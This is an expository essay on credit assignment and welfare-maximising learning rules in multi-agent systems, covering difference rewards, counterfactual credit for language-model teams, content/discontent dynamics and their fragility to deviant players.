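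With a very large number of drivers, a city can achieve the optimal half-and-half split by charging a toll worth $x$ hours on the narrow road, where $x$ is the share of drivers on it. This marginal-cost toll raises the road's total cost, counting both time and toll, to $2x$ hours, so selfish drivers fill it only until $2x=1$. At that split, someone on the narrow road travels for 30 minutes and pays a toll worth another 30, so they are no better off than before. The whole gain is in the toll revenue, and drivers benefit only if the city spends it on them. Software agents don't have this problem, because their reward is just a number used in training.

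*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) describes an approach that replaces agents' goals with ones that serve the whole system. Tolls are a special case of this approach.

### A bar with 168 customers

Giving every agent the total $G$ as its reward would be simpler, and an agent would still gain only when the group does. But in a large group, $G$ changes mostly because of what others do, so an agent can hardly tell whether its own choice helped. The difference reward subtracts most of the change caused by others.

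In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) measured how much this matters. Every week, each of 168 simulated agents picks one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with $y$ visitors is worth $y\,e^{-y/6}$ in total, which peaks at about 2.2 with six visitors. Each agent keeps an estimate of the reward for each night and updates only the estimate for the night it just tried.

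When each night's value was divided equally among its visitors, the agents spread out evenly, with about 24 on every night, and the total in a typical run was 3.25 a week. With the difference reward, six agents came on each of six nights, the other 132 came on the seventh, and the total was 13.05.

The formula shows why the 132 agents stay there. If one moved to a night with six visitors, its equal share would rise from almost nothing to 0.31, so an agent rewarded by equal shares would move. But the move would lower that night's total value from 2.21 to 2.18, so the agent's difference reward would be negative. The best total here requires most agents to accept a worthless night, which is fine for software but would be hard to ask of customers.

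Agents rewarded with $G$ eventually reached the best total too, but took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents with the difference reward. They also needed attendance figures for all seven nights, while an agent with the difference reward only needed to know how many others came on the night it attended.

### When one agent's effects spread

The proof that $D_i$ and $G$ move together assumes that no other agent reacts to agent $i$'s action. If others do react, deleting that action from the record leaves their reactions in place. The second term of $D_i$ then still depends on what agent $i$ did, so $D_i$ and $G$ may not move together.

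Wolpert and Tumer solve this by deleting everything that the agent's action affected. The resulting record doesn't have to be physically possible, so the designer can avoid simulating what would have happened, but still has to know what the action affected. In a system where every action eventually affects everything else, nothing would be left, so the second term would be a constant and the difference reward would be as noisy as $G$.

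Wolpert and Tumer tested a rough approximation of the difference reward on simulated data networks, in which routers learned where to send packets. In a version of Braess's network, adding a link raised the average cost per packet from 72.0 to 87.4 when every router used the shortest path. With the approximate difference reward, the average rose from 72.3 to 73.4. They report that costs across their tests were up to 32% higher with shortest-path routing than with this reward, though one of their results shows a 41% gap.

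In the main experiments, however, a version of the algorithm with full knowledge of the network's traffic made about half of the decisions. Without this help, the learning routers did about as badly as shortest-path routing in Braess's network, and worse than shortest-path routing in a larger network. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the reward is well designed than that simple learners can optimise it.

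The difference reward also can't help when an improvement requires several agents to change together. Suppose two agents produce a total of 10 if both use a new system, 5 if both use the old one, and 0 if they use different ones. If both start with the old system, switching alone would reduce the total from 5 to 0, so neither agent switches.

### Credit within teams of language models

Developers who train several language models to work together face the same choice of reward. A team usually gets a single score for its final answer, and each model's training depends on how much of that score it receives.

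Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained pairs in which a Thinker writes out its reasoning and a Solver then gives the answer. With a shared reward, the Thinker gets credit even for answers that the Solver would have found alone. They instead based the Thinker's reward on the team's score minus the score of a Solver working without it. This raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, by 1 to 2.2 percentage points over the shared reward for the four base models tested. Results on other problems were uneven. On one competition set, accuracy rose by 15 points for one model and fell by 12.5 for another. The method used more computation, and it has no equivalent for the Solver, since a team without a Solver gives no answer.

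Removing an agent is only one possible comparison. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* explains that the designer can subtract any quantity that doesn't depend on the agent's own action. Under mild approximations, comparing what the agent did with the average of what it might have done gives the clearest signal, but this is harder to calculate.

In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) make this kind of comparison for individual messages. They return to the point in the transcript where an agent wrote a message, sample several messages it could have written instead, and let the rest of the team finish the task from each one. A message's credit is its average final score minus the average for the alternatives. If the transcript contains everything the agents read, these re-runs show what each message would have led to, apart from sampling noise.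 In a two-agent team, four re-runs per message ranked the alternatives almost as well as 16 did, and much better than a separate model trained to predict the scores. Teams trained this way reached 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% for teams whose agents all received the same score.

The method is less useful in longer chains. To test its reliability, Chen and colleagues split the re-runs for the first message into two halves and checked whether both ranked the alternatives in the same order. The rank correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. It fell mainly because the first of ten messages made almost no difference to the final answer, so there was very little credit to measure. Testing four versions of all ten messages with four re-runs each still takes 160 partial runs per problem. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration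 Traces* (2026), a survey, found no other method that estimates credit for individual messages this way, and lists the growing amount of computation as its limitation. Re-running a transcript also can't undo what an agent did outside it, such as changing a database.

### Content and discontent agents

For some systems, nobody can calculate the difference reward. Each turbine in a wind farm slows the wind for the turbines behind it, and engineers don't understand these interactions well enough to predict how much power the farm would produce without a given turbine. *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) presents a rule designed for this problem, which uses only an agent's own actions and payoffs.

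Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Each agent remembers a baseline action, a baseline payoff and a "mood", which is a label that is either content or discontent. The rule has two settings: a small number $\varepsilon$, and a number $c$ at least as large as the number of agents. In each round:

1. A content agent repeats its baseline action, except that with probability $\varepsilon^c$ it tries another action at random. A discontent agent always picks an action at random.
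2. If a content agent repeats its baseline action and gets its baseline payoff, nothing changes.
3. Otherwise the agent takes its latest action and payoff $u$ as its new baseline. It becomes content with probability $\varepsilon^{1-u}$, and discontent otherwise.

High payoffs make an agent much more likely to become content. If the agents decide independently, the probability that all $n$ of them become content with a combination of actions is the product

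$$\varepsilon^{1-u_1}\times\cdots\times\varepsilon^{1-u_n}=\varepsilon^{\,n-W},$$

where $W$ is the sum of their payoffs. The multiplication turns individual payoffs into total welfare, although no agent ever sees that total.

Marden and colleagues illustrate the rule with a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 1/2 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2/3 and the other gets 0. Two discontent players accept mutual cooperation with probability $\varepsilon$ and each of the other three outcomes with probability $\varepsilon^{4/3}$. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, these probabilities are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Once the players accept an outcome, they keep playing it until one of them experiments, which almost always makes both discontent again. They therefore both cooperate about 10/13 of the time, or 77%.

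A smaller $\varepsilon$ raises this share but makes the players switch between outcomes less often. With $c=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, they stay with each outcome for about 500,000 rounds. At $\varepsilon=0.000001$ they cooperate 97% of the time, but if they settle on mutual defection first, they stay there for about 500 billion rounds.

The guarantee also requires that no group of agents is unaffected by the rest, because discontent agents must be able to disturb content ones. Suppose player 1 gets 1/2 from action A and 1/4 from action B, whatever player 2 does. If both play A, player 2 gets 1/4, and if both play B, player 2 gets 3/4. Player 2 cannot disturb player 1 when discontent, so the pair can settle on both playing A, for a total of 3/4, even though both playing B would give them a total of 1.

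Players who keep cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma have a regret of 1/6 per round, since defecting against the same moves would have earned them 2/3 instead of 1/2. A rule that maximises welfare in every such game therefore can't be a no-regret rule. Such a rule also counts only the players' welfare. If competing sellers all used it, they would tend towards the prices that maximise their joint profit, and buyers would pay more.

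### One bit of communication

*Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-Bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2025) replaces moods with a signal. In each of the first $K$ rounds, agents act at random, and then each broadcasts a 1 with probability $\varepsilon^{1-u}$ and a 0 otherwise. If everyone broadcasts a 1, each agent adds a point to the action it just played. After $K$ rounds, each agent switches permanently to its action with the most points. The probability that everyone broadcasts a 1 is again $\varepsilon^{n-W}$, so the best combination collects the most points.

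Regret here is measured against the best possible total welfare rather than an agent's own best action. Over $T$ rounds, this regret grows in proportion to $\log T$, because nearly all of it comes from the random rounds at the start.

The bound has two important conditions. One is that there must be only one best combination. Chicken has two, and since the drivers choose their actions separately, nothing ensures that they choose the same one. The other is that $\varepsilon$ must be below $(M+\delta)^{-1/\Delta}$, where $M$ is the number of possible combinations, $\Delta$ is the difference in welfare between the best and second-best, and $\delta$ is any positive number. When agents set no minimum payoffs, the number of random rounds is

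$$K=\frac{\ln(4MT\xi^2)}{2\xi^2},\qquad \xi=\frac{\delta}{M^2}\,\varepsilon^{\,n-W_2},$$

where $W_2$ is the second-best welfare. In Marden and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, $M=4$ and $\Delta=1/3$, so with $\delta=1$, $\varepsilon$ has to be just below 1/125. For a game of 10 billion rounds, the formula gives about 370 million random rounds. This is far more than the players would normally need. After 10,000 rounds, each would have about 24 points for cooperating and 8 for defecting.

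In a simulation with ten agents, the new rule could find the best combination if it explored for long enough. Marden and colleagues' rule spent almost none of 10 billion rounds at that combination, even with the best tested value of $\varepsilon$, and its average welfare was about 11% below the best possible.

The newer rule relies on every signal reaching every agent. In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (Kiremitci and Sayin, 2026), agents pass tables of recent signals to their neighbours over connections that may fail. They also broadcast a 1 only if they could gain little by changing their own action, so they look for the best approximate equilibrium instead of the best total. In the prisoner's dilemma above, this means mutual defection unless the players tolerate a possible gain of 1/6 from switching.

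### Why good equilibria are hard to reach

Ideally, agents would have both no regret and high welfare. No-regret learners can approach some coarse correlated equilibrium very quickly. For example, when all players use the methods in *Cautious Optimism* (Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina, 2025), each player's total regret grows only as $\log T$. Reaching an equilibrium with high welfare is much harder.

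Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm (2024), in *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning*, studied how many rounds this takes in two-player games with $m$ actions each. The players use one pair of independent mixed strategies in each round, so the record of $T$ rounds is a mixture of $T$ pairs. A coarse correlated equilibrium made of a single pair is a Nash equilibrium, and finding the best one is NP-hard. Mixtures of $m$ pairs can produce any joint distribution, so linear programming can find the best equilibrium quickly.

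The paper proves that the problem remains NP-hard with almost as many as $m$ pairs, for instance with $m^{0.99}$. So unless P = NP, learners whose steps can be computed quickly can't always get very close to the best equilibrium in substantially fewer than $m$ rounds, even if they know all the payoffs and plan their moves together. The proof turns a network into a game in which a short, near-optimal record of play would reveal a large group of nodes that are all connected to one another. Even roughly approximating the largest such group is NP-hard.

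The difficulty comes from combining the two aims, since without the regret condition a computer could check all $m^2$ cells of the payoff table and choose the one with the highest total. The barrier matters little in a small game, since 20 possible prices would require only about 20 rounds. It matters more when each action is a whole plan, such as a route through a city, because there can be billions of possible plans. In games with many players and a compact description, finding the best coarse correlated equilibrium is typically NP-hard even with no limit on the number of rounds.

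### One player who doesn't follow the rule

Marden and colleagues' guarantee assumes that everyone uses their rule. Random faults needn't break it, since *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances* (2016) proves a similar result for agents affected by independent random disturbances. A single player who behaves differently is a bigger problem. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) analyses several such players.

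A player who always acts at random keeps changing the others' payoffs. In the long run all the others are discontent, and every combination of actions occurs equally often.

A player who never changes action can also greatly reduce total welfare, even if that action is part of the best combination. In one three-player game, the best combination of actions gives a total payoff of 1.0, of which player 2 receives 0.9. If player 3 always plays its action from that combination, player 2 can no longer affect player 1's payoff. Player 1 then chooses the action that earns it 0.1 instead of 0, and the total falls to 0.2.

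A selfish player can exploit the rule by distorting its own payoffs. Shah and Marden use a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 0.5 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0.8 and the other gets 0. Player 1 could follow the rule but replace its payoff of 0.8 with 0.9, 0.5 with 0.02, and 0.2 with 0.01.

| Player 1, player 2 | True total | Total with player 1's distorted payoffs |
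|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Defect, cooperate | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Defect, defect | 0.40 | 0.21 |

The players now settle on the outcome in which player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates, so player 1 gets 0.8 instead of 0.5. The same trick works against any rule that uses only a player's own actions and payoffs and always leads to the highest total payoff, because the other players can't tell the distorted game from a real one. Shah and Marden also prove that no rule using so little information can withstand a random or stubborn player in every game. They suggest that a robust rule may need communication so that players can detect who is deviating.

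### What each approach demands

Difference rewards require the designer to know much more, because the designer has to measure total welfare and work out what it would be without each agent. When this is possible, agents can learn quickly. The 168 bar customers needed only a few hundred weeks, while the content-and-discontent rule failed with ten agents over 10 billion rounds. The two games are different, but the gap is large enough to be meaningful.

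Difference rewards also work better when one player never changes its action. Suppose player 1 always cooperates in Shah and Marden's prisoner's dilemma. Under the content-and-discontent rule, player 2 learns to defect, because that raises its own payoff from 0.5 to 0.8. With a difference reward, player 2 would cooperate, because defecting reduces the total from 1.0 to 0.8.

To use difference rewards, someone has to get the agents to accept them, and the designer has to know the agents' true payoffs. This is easy for a company that trains all its own agents and much harder when the agents have different owners. The second-price auction encourages honest reporting by charging the winner for the harm it does to others. If both bidders report truthfully, the winner's profit is its own value minus the runner-up's, which is exactly its difference reward. Learning can undermine this, as it did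 with Kolumbus and Nisan's bidding agents. The losing agent often bid below its user's value, so the winner paid less than the harm it did, and users could profit by exaggerating their values.
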